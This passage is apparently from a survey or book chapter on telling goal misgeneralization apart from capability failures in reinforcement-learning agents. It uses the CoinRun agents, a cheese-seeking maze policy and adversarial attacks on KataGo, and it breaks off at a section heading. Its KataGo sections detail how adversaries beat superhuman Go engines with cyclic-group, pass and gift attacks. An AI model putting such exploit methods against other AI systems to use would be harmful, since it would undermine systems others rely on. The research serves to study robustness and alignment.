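The quick-tuning test from the previous section gives a partial answer. Armstrong and colleagues built a system that compares images from the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and proposes two possible goals, in effect "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". After a person picked the first, the agent trained on the system's estimate of that reward for another 100,000 timesteps, which is brief compared with the 200 million used to train the standard agent. The tuned agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels and would turn back for a coin it had passed.

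This suggests a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because a little tuning brought out much of the right behaviour. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and coins may be simple enough that a network could learn to detect them within 100,000 timesteps.

More recent studies of goal misgeneralization, including *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, have mostly measured behaviour in other environments. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained over 100 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then offered them pairs of objects. They could predict many of the choices from the agents' training history. However, the choices alone do not show whether an agent detected the object it passed up.

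A better test for CoinRun would start with pairs of images that differ only in whether there is a coin in the middle of the level. Researchers could train a probe on each layer to detect the coin, then test it with coins in positions it had not seen. They would need to run the same test on an untrained network, because the coin is visible in the pixels and even random filters will pass some information about it to the next layer.

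The researchers could then freeze the convolutional layers and retrain only the actor's branch on levels with moved coins. If the agent quickly learned to collect the coins, the frozen layers must already have carried the information it needed, and the original problem would be a goal failure. If it learned only after the researchers unfroze those layers, it had been unable to see the coin well enough. That might still count as a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition if the extra training was short, but fixing it would mean changing the agent's perception as well as its choice of target.

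Another possibility is that the agent was aiming for coins but could recognise them only beside a wall. Researchers could test this by copying the activations that a coin produces at the end of one level to the coin's position in the middle of another. If the agent then went to that spot, it had the right goal but faulty perception. The critic's estimates make this explanation unlikely, because a visible coin had no significant effect on them even at the end of the level, where the agent had always found it. But the critic does not choose the agent's moves, so researchers would have to run the test on the actor.

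## A maze agent that chooses between the cheese and the corner

Researchers have run tests of this kind on another agent, a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the idea for this kind of task to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

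*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the trained network, which has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step, the network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses a move. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and the mouse always starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earns a reward and ends the episode. After training for 200 million timesteps, the mouse got the cheese in nearly every episode.

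Unlike the CoinRun agents, the mouse could not succeed in training by always running to the same place, because the cheese was often a few squares away from the corner. The network therefore had to learn to detect cheese. Langosco and colleagues also trained versions with other cheese regions, and the two with the smallest regions (one and two squares across) did not pursue cheese outside the top-right block at all.

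### Predicting the choice from distances

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the mouse's choice from the layout of the maze. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner parted at some point, which they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

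- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger any of these was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

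An earlier research post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), with the same title as the paper, describes two mazes that illustrate this. In one, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to get cheese near the corner. In the other, it skips cheese that is only two squares out of its way but farther from the corner. An agent that gave the cheese and the corner fixed values, each discounted by the number of steps needed to reach it, would normally have more reason to take the shorter detour.

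The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is also odd, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away, and a good route-finder would count only steps. Mini and colleagues are cautious about this result because straight-line distance and the number of steps to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886).

They take the predictability of the choice as evidence that the mouse has several goals and that the layout affects which one it pursues. But a mouse that always aimed for the cheese and was bad at finding long or unfamiliar routes would also fail more often when these distances were large, so the statistics fit a goal failure and a capability failure about equally well.

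### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. They looked at the activations with the cheese in different places and found eleven channels that tracked its location. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere.

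To find out whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should affect the mouse only when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the locations differed and in 11% when they matched.

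The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else that affects the mouse's moves. A second measure gave a weaker contrast. On average across every open square in 30 mazes, resampling changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze had cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when it had cheese in the same place. For eleven other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The effect may look so small because the average gives little weight to the few junctions where the location of the cheese matters.

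These channels track the cheese whether the mouse pursues it or ignores it. Convolutional layers pass information only a short way across the image at a time, so halfway through the network, the activations around distant cheese cannot depend much on where the mouse is. So when the mouse heads for the corner, the simplest perceptual explanation, that the network failed to detect the cheese, is unlikely. Nobody has shown as clearly that the CoinRun agents detect a coin they ignore.

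Other networks that go to the corner may work differently. Colognese and Jozdien (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, trained probes to locate the cheese in three networks of the same design: one that pursues cheese, one that goes to the top-right corner, and one that is untrained. In the middle and later layers, the probes did better on the cheese-seeking network than on the other two. The corner-seeking network may discard much of the information about the cheese, like the gridworld network that cannot detect the goal marker. The researchers also added a red gem that the cheese-seeking network did not need, and its later layers retained roughly as much information about the gem as an untrained network's did.

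### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues next set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a spot with no cheese. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route:

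score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps and each p is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at that step. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are scores per step and not success rates. A mouse with a 0.647 chance of making each right move would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after some wandering.

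Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The mouse was also less likely to go to target squares far from the route between its starting point and the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. The edits failed in much the same places where the mouse ignores real cheese.

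That pattern suggests that the eleven channels encode the cheese's location and something later in the network determines how much that location affects the mouse's moves. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues made a similar point, asking why they treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation when it could just encode a belief about where the cheese is. A reply defended "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to the cheese, which would include such channels.

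An edit that redirects a skilled agent may have changed its target or only its representation of where the target is, and the diagnosis depends on which one changed.

The same ambiguity applies to another intervention. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese when the mouse is at its starting square. Subtracting this vector throughout a run made the mouse much less likely to seek the cheese, but it still travelled competently towards the corner. Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the vector marks cheese as present, because marking visible cheese again adds no information. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although in a few it did not.

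They also looked for activity related to the corner. They edited a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher point at the top right, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, and they could also subtract the cheese vector at the same time to get both effects. However, subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there. This vector, too, might make the later layers respond as if more of the maze were open at the top right, without changing how strongly the corner attracts the mouse.

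### A channel that signals "up"

Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked at the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the network's choice of move. Betley made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route from the mouse to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. In these mazes and rotated copies of them, the activations of channel 121 added up to about 36 when the route led up and to no more than about 10 when it led in another direction.

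Betley then collected 2,000 larger mazes in which the mouse was at a decision square and the channel's total was above 30. Half had the cheese in the training region and half had it elsewhere.

| Location of the cheese | Route to the cheese led up | Route to the corner led up | Mouse's most likely move was up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training region | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Elsewhere | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |

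In the training region, a strong signal almost always marked the way to the cheese. Elsewhere, it more often marked the way to the corner, but the mouse still followed it. Channel 73 showed nearly the same pattern for "right". Distance may explain some of the contrast, since decision squares in the training-region group were closer on average to both the cheese and the corner, and Betley did not control for this.

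To test whether the channel influenced the mouse, Betley set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up in such mazes, so Betley predicted that silencing an "up" signal would help. With the channel set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of mazes, up from 40%. In 15.7% of mazes it found the cheese only with the edit, and in 3.5% only without it.

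This shows that channel 121 pushes the mouse upward. The edit would probably hurt a mouse that needed to go up, so we can't conclude that it is a general repair. The channel also works alongside many others. When Betley silenced 16 important channels at once in one maze, many of the mouse's moves changed, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

### A pull towards the corner or a misread route

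We can interpret channel 121 in two ways. The first is as a goal failure, in which the network correctly works out the way to the cheese but also responds to the way to the corner, and the corner sometimes has more influence on the move.

In the second case, the network aims only for the cheese but gets the route wrong. In training, the way to the cheese was nearly always also the way to the top right, so the network could have learned to compute the second in place of the first. If the cheese were somewhere else, the network would register its location correctly but compute the wrong direction. This would be a capability failure, specifically in planning.

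Betley's hypothesis, which is closer to the first interpretation, is that different components push for different moves, the last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse goes to the cheese if the total in that direction is larger. Betley's "wild guess" about why some components respond to the corner is that the mouse may have learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese only later, and that training stopped once the mouse was succeeding, before the old goal had disappeared.

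More recent work on other maze agents makes this guess more plausible. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one kind of object, then trained them further to reach another. After the second stage, the agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task. This evidence is indirect, because these agents had two training stages with different goals and the mouse had only one.

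### Several motives that depend on context

A commenter pointed out that Betley's hypothesis resembles *shard theory*, and Betley agreed. Shard theory describes an agent as a collection of "shards", which are influences on its decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. Turner and colleagues had already interpreted the mouse in these terms. On this view, the mouse has several goals rather than a single one that training got right or wrong, and the layout of the maze affects how strongly each goal influences its next move.

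This idea predicts that the cheese should have most influence in situations that resemble past rewards, where it is close to both the mouse and the top-right corner. The distance statistics fit this. Before the project began, Turner proposed checking for an effect of straight-line distance, reasoning that a shard could respond to how near the cheese looks as well as to how long the walk is. The idea also predicts that researchers should be able to weaken one motive without damaging the mouse's ability to find its way, as the cheese vector appeared to do. The circuits for a motive might also be spread across the network, which fits the finding that eleven channels that track the cheese do not account for all of its influence.

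The theory is hard to refute with this kind of evidence because it does not specify in advance how many shards an agent has or exactly when each becomes active. Turner and colleagues originally expected a cheese shard and a corner shard, and dismissed other behaviour as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither place, and in others it heads roughly towards the corner but settles well below it. Adding another shard could accommodate each case, but would explain it only if the added shard also predicted what the mouse would do in new mazes.

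### Mazes without walls

*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested the same network in 15 × 15 mazes with no walls. This helps distinguish the two interpretations because there are no corridors to get lost in. If the mouse always aimed for the cheese, it should have headed there from anywhere in the room.

The cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was near it. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers also became much smaller once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. That effect was largest in a layer that feeds the value output, so part of it may reflect the critic's estimates. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates did not match the agent's moves.

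At almost every layer, probes could nevertheless detect whether there was cheese in the room, wherever the mouse was. Even at the policy output, a probe was correct about 90% of the time. Information about distant cheese apparently passes through most of the network without much effect on behaviour.

This counts against the idea that the mouse only misreads routes, but the same experiments also count against a simple pull towards the corner. With no cheese in the room, the mouse headed for the top right when it was near an edge or another corner, but in the middle it had no clear preferred direction. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that a maze-trained network consistently moved towards the top right even when the maze had no goal.

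A room without walls is very unlike the training mazes, and removing the walls could itself disrupt whatever the network uses to choose a direction. This objection applies to both interpretations. The table compares how well each fits the main results.

| Result | The corner competes with the cheese | The network misreads the route |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse reaches the cheese less often when it is far away or far from the corner | The cheese has less influence in situations unlike those that earned reward | Long or unfamiliar routes cause more mistakes |
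| The network tracks cheese that the mouse does not pursue | The corner has more influence on the move | The location is right but the direction is wrong |
| When channel 121 does not mark the way to the cheese, it marks the way to the corner | Fits directly | Fits if the network uses the way to the corner as a substitute |
| Silencing channel 121 helps when the cheese is at the bottom right | The edit removes part of the pull towards the corner | The edit removes a misleading direction |
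| Distant cheese has little effect in a room without walls | Fits if the pull of the cheese is local | Fits only if the missing walls also disrupt the network |

The third row supports the competing pull, but less strongly than it might seem. A faulty route-finder should sometimes send the mouse into a dead end, yet every strong "up" signal Betley found pointed to the cheese or the corner. However, many decision squares have only three exits, and the mouse came in through one of them, usually from below or from the left, so an "up" signal could rarely have pointed anywhere else.

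### Experiments that would separate the two

A simple control could make Betley's intervention more informative. After the edit, the mouse found the cheese in many mazes where it had previously failed. The rest of the network may already have been computing the right route, with channel 121 overriding it. But the mouse starts at the bottom left and the cheese was at the bottom right, so a mouse that no longer tends to go up might drift along the bottom of the maze and find the cheese by accident. Researchers could repeat the edit with the cheese hidden and count how often the mouse still reaches that square. If it gets there just as often, the original improvement is weak evidence that the network can find its way to the cheese.

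A second experiment would use probes at decision squares where the mouse goes to the corner. Researchers would train a linear probe on a late layer to read the correct first step towards the cheese, then test it on new mazes with the cheese in new places. As in the proposed CoinRun test, they would compare the results with those from an untrained network and use a probe too simple to solve the maze itself. If the probe could read the correct step even when the mouse went to the corner, the network would have computed the way to the cheese without using it, as a competing pull predicts. If the probe failed only in mazes where the mouse went to the corner, that would suggest the network had misread the route, although the direction could still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

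To confirm that the corner competes with the cheese, researchers would have to remove the corner's pull. They could look for activity in the late layers that changes with the route to the corner but not with the route to the cheese, using pairs of mazes in which moving a wall alters only one of the two routes. They would then suppress that activity in new mazes, with the cheese in many different places. If the corner had been competing with the cheese, the mouse should take the correct route to cheese it used to ignore, even when the route has several turns. If the network had been misreading the route to the cheese, the mouse should stop favouring the corner but still fail to find the cheese.

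## Why Go engines lose groups that form a ring

The maze experiments don't show whether the mouse has the wrong target or takes a wrong route to the right one. Go engines are a clearer case, because the game's only goal is to win and the engines estimate their chance of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available engine, even at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human. The opponent wins by capturing a *cyclic group*, a large ring of connected stones.

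### The rules and the engine

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. A chain with one liberty left is in *atari*. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) explains that a *group*, unlike a chain, can include stones that belong together without touching directly. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

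The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the rules in these experiments, players score points for their stones and for the empty areas that only their stones border. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

KataGo has a neural network with a policy output and a value output, which here estimates the chance of winning. It combines them in a tree search. The search starts from the current position, follows a promising line of play, adds one new position at the end of it, and uses the network's estimate for that position to update the average for every move along the line. On its own turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

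V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V̄(c) is the average estimate for the positions examined after c, and π(c) is the policy's probability for c. S is the number of positions examined from this point on, S(c) is the number that follow c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has hardly tried. The search therefore spends little time on a danger that the network rates as unlikely, which can delay the correction of a wrong estimate.

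The number of *visits* is the number of positions the engine examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and that above about 128 visits it plays better than any human. The network learned by playing against itself. Training pushed the policy towards the moves that the search preferred, and the value towards the actual results of the games.

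### An opponent that novices can beat

The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
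| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. On a public server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its wins must therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

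An expert on the team analyzed one typical game. KataGo was ahead within ten moves. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked dead, and KataGo's stones gradually enclosed it. From move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded those stones, which by then were forming a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

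In games like this, KataGo's value output typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

The expert also learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. The attack therefore does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones that only a program could find.

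### Signs of a false estimate

KataGo's value output stayed high as the ring came under threat, which suggests that nothing in the network's output reflected the danger. If KataGo had been pursuing something other than a win, its value output could have fallen without any change in how it played. This evidence is not enough on its own to rule out a wrong goal, because the CoinRun agents' value outputs were a poor guide to their policies' goals.

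KataGo's moves fit its false estimate that the ring is safe. A player that is far ahead and believes all its groups are safe has no reason to defend one. KataGo's moves are therefore what one would expect from a player that is trying to win but has misjudged the position.

Search provides stronger evidence. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. At 1,600 visits, the setting in the original games, it chose a losing move in all ten. At 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight. More search extends the lines of play until the ring is captured, and the same network then evaluates the resulting positions, so the engine's goal has not changed. Since the engine changes its move to avoid those positions, the network must rate them as bad once the ring is gone, even though it fails to predict the capture.

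Those ten positions came from games against an earlier, weaker version of the adversary. KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost to the final version at a million visits. The final adversary apparently learned to set its traps further ahead. In a sample of its wins against heavy search, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's wins against light search. The two results are compatible because each extra move multiplies the number of lines to examine.

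The behavioural test from the gridworld section would probably misclassify this failure. KataGo loses while making moves that look purposeful, so the loss would count as goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1 of Langosco and colleagues, even if winning the game was the goal that best explained those moves.

### Did KataGo learn only to beat itself?

Another explanation is that KataGo does have the wrong goal. It trained only against itself, so winning and beating a copy of itself earned the same reward. Beating a copy would then be the proxy goal, and facing a different opponent would be the distribution shift. A 99% estimate of its chance of winning might be correct for a game against a copy that also overlooks the ring.

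The two goals lead to different moves only if the engine bets on its opponent missing the capture. Once the capture is a move or two away, a copy with a little search would find it too, so an engine trained to beat its copy would still have to defend.

A change to KataGo's training also counts against the rival explanation. David Wu, who created KataGo, reported in 2023 that its training run had begun starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. Within two months, the policy and value outputs had shifted dramatically on many such positions. The network was still playing copies of itself, so if its old estimates had correctly predicted how such games end, training on more of them should have changed its outputs little. The argument has a gap, because the copies' play also changes during training, which changes the results the network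 is learning to predict.

A network that never played itself, and so could not have learned the goal of beating its own copy, also had much the same weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained this convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. On 24 of the adversary's games, they put the probability of a successful attack on it at 70.44%.

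Self-play may still help explain why KataGo's error lasted so long, since two copies that rarely build vulnerable rings will rarely exploit each other's mistakes in judging them. But that would only explain why a false estimate survived training. It wouldn't mean that KataGo had a different goal.

### Counting liberties round a ring

In a convolutional network with filters three points wide, each layer passes information only to neighbouring points. To count a long group's liberties, the network must therefore relay partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suggests that it learns to send these counts along the group in each direction, adding liberties on the way. This works for a group with ends or branches, but on a ring the counts can keep going round and include the same liberties repeatedly.

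Suppose a Black group has 20 stones and three liberties, each next to a different stone. At every step, each stone passes a count to its neighbor in each direction. That count is the stone's own liberties plus the count it just received from the neighbor on the other side. A stone's estimate of the whole group's liberties is its own liberties plus the two counts it receives.

If the stones form a line, the counts stop growing when they have covered everything up to the two ends, which takes at most 19 steps. The total at every stone is then 3. Now suppose the same 20 stones form the outline of a 6 × 6 square. White stones line the inside and leave the four central points empty, so Black's three liberties are all outside the ring. After 20 steps, the count from each direction has gone all the way round and includes all three liberties. At a stone with no liberties of its own, the two counts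 add up to 6, and each further lap adds another 6.

| Steps | Estimate on a line | Estimate on a ring | True number |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 60 | 3 | 18 | 3 |

An error this large can change which side the network judges to be winning. Suppose the White stones outside the ring are safe, so Black can save the ring only by capturing the White stones inside it. That takes at least four moves, and White needs only three to capture the ring, so Black loses the race even when moving first. If the network's count for Black is six or more, Black appears to be winning the race and able to play elsewhere safely.

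In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, described the same idea as walking along a group in every direction and counting until the group ends. On a ring, the walk never ends. Wu called this an oversimplification and said the network might be counting eyes as well as liberties. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops appear in almost every game.

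Wu estimates that probably fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. A method that ignores such rings is right nearly all the time, and one that handled them would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from edited positions. Wu compared a ring around an enemy group with two variants in which the surrounding stones did not link up into a ring. KataGo consistently misjudged the ring positions but had no trouble with the variants. This was true whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

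Wang and colleagues made an even smaller change to a position from a real game, switching the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and did not change which groups could survive, any group's liberties, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently.

A commenter thought that repeated counting couldn't fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving groups with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because if the engine copes with interior liberties when there is no ring and fails when there is one, the ring must be what matters. Wu was more than 70% confident that the account was broadly right, or at least that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons for the failure.

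The edits show that closing the ring causes the error, but not that the network counts anything twice, since any fault triggered by a closed ring would produce the same results. A simple miscount of liberties also seems unlikely. As Wang and colleagues note, a hand-written routine already supplies liberty counts to KataGo's network as part of its input, because earlier engines sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups. The fault may lie in a broader estimate of the group's strength, which also depends on its eyes and on neighbouring groups.

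Whether this is a failure of perceiving, planning or selecting a target depends on what the network gets wrong. A wrong count of liberties or eyes would be a capability failure in perception, because it is a mistake about the present board. If the network has the right facts but wrongly predicts that the group will survive, that would be a capability failure in prediction.

### The pass attack and the gift attack

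Wang and colleagues had first found a different way to beat KataGo. This adversary takes one corner and scatters stones through the areas that KataGo controls. KataGo, playing without search, then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Because the scattered stones are still on the board, KataGo gets no points for the empty areas around them and loses. The attack won 99.9% of games and took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

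In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last stone, its value output was above 99.5% in every game. It predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move from losing by about 86.

This failure is harder to diagnose than the ring failure. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. By that standard, KataGo had won and was right to pass. It was arguably competently pursuing a win under a different scoring rule, which would make this a goal failure.

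Wang and colleagues reject the suggestion that KataGo was following human custom, because they had turned off its options for human-style play and the network receives the rules in force as an input. But KataGo trained on many rule sets. Wu estimated that the one in force made up only a few percent of the data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting versions whose differences should not matter here. The network could have learned a habit that suits the other rules, or it could have learned the right rule and miscounted the points.

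More search does not show whether the pass attack exploits a wrong scoring rule or a wrong forecast. KataGo became immune to the attack at only 32 visits, but a search that tries passing reaches the end of the game, where the program supplies the true score, and that would correct either error equally easily. With the ring, the search can stop long before the end of the game, and the low value it gives to losing the stones comes from the network's own estimates. A more useful test of the pass attack would be to give the network the same final position under different rules and check whether its value output changes when the true result does.

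To block the attack, the researchers wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still play outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. Repeating the training against the protected engine produced the adversary that captures rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in a KataGo network from December 2023. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The adversary has arranged the board so that the recapture would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. A group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively dead then survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

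KataGo seems to lose here because it fails to predict the next few moves. A scoring rule cannot explain the mistake, since KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, its input marks the moves that the rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped it even without the rule. Consistent with this, the attack succeeds much less often above about 1,000 search visits, because the danger is always a small, fixed number of moves away. In a ring attack, by contrast, the decisive mistake can come much earlier than the capture.

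### Training against the attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions that Wu had selected, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. But when researchers trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it learned new versions of the ring attack that worked.

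Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the results for adversaries trained against each network.

| KataGo network | Training against rings | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | – |
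| May 2023 | 5 months of seeded games | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year of seeded games | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years, with positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| Separate defence | Nine rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% |

The rising figures show that each defence left other rings it could not handle. They do not mean that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The new attacks varied the size and position of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, and someone who can beat one version of the attack can almost certainly beat them all.

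This complicates the quick-tuning test of Shah and colleagues. In the first of the nine rounds of training, KataGo's results against the original adversary levelled off after about 14 GPU-days, less than 0.1% of the roughly 21,700 used to train the network. If the new setting is a game against that one adversary, KataGo looks capable, and the test would point towards a goal failure. If the new setting includes ring attacks in general, nine rounds were not enough, which looks like a capability failure. The second reading fits the evidence better, because KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings without learning to judge rings in general.

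### An engine without convolution

Wu tested three other engines, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, by hand, and all of them badly misjudged rings. Like KataGo, they used convolutional networks and trained by self-play, so either feature could have been responsible. Wu declined to predict whether a transformer would do better.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a different architecture would avoid this weakness by training a Go engine with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. Counts therefore don't have to travel from neighbour to neighbour. With heavy search, the engine played at roughly the level of the best human players. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to a ring adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had trained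 only against convolutional networks and plays like a beginner.

The transformer also failed on a pair of positions like those used by Wu and Wang and colleagues. Black was winning on an 11 × 11 board with a ring, but at 512 visits the engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Swapping one stone broke the ring and lowered this estimate to 1.7%. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits lowered it to 6.5%.

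Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. Their result shows that networks without convolution can also have this fault, but repeated counting could still be the cause. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but if rings are rare in its training games, it might still learn to add up a group piece by piece, because that nearly always works.

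The network's design can still affect how vulnerable it is. When Ju and colleagues mixed transformer blocks with convolutional ones and trained on the same human games, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This does not directly conflict with the result for the all-transformer engine, which learned from self-play instead of human games.

The scarcity of rings in training is the part of Wu's explanation that has held up best. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a similar error in a problem without a ring, where Black saves a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. A network rated one position in the solution at 0.99 for White on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too rare in the training data.

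Language models that play Go also have trouble with large groups. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a model had to judge the same move in two positions, one where the move put a group in atari and one where it did not. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and it was less accurate for larger groups, perhaps because it had difficulty tracking liberties across many stones. However, the model was far weaker at Go than KataGo, and the test did not involve rings.

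The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the larger networks KataGo began releasing that month, or any later networks, have learned to judge rings in general.

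## What a Go engine's activations show when a ring closes

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the error inside KataGo by comparing its activations on boards with a closed ring and on nearly identical boards without one. They found two or three channels that change sharply when the ring closes. These channels may be an internal signature of the failure, but it is not yet clear what they represent.

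### Boards that differ by a stone or two

The comparison used four minimal pairs.

| Source of the boards | Difference between the two boards | Effect on the ring | State of the ringed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand, with few moves available | Two adjacent stones change colour | Breaks it | Doomed |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Breaks it | Doomed |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | One stone moves by one point | Leaves a gap that could still close | Safe |
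| The same game by the adversary | The most recent stone moves | None, because the ring is already broken | Not relevant |

The second pair is the one-stone edit described in the previous section. The edits in the first and third pairs are just as minor and don't change the score, the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still judged the two boards made by hand very differently. The last pair is a control to check whether moving any stone near a broken ring affects the same channels.

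The researchers ran the network without search, so the results depend only on the network itself. They recorded activations at each of its main convolutional layers, from the input to the last layer before the outputs.

### Nine versions of the network

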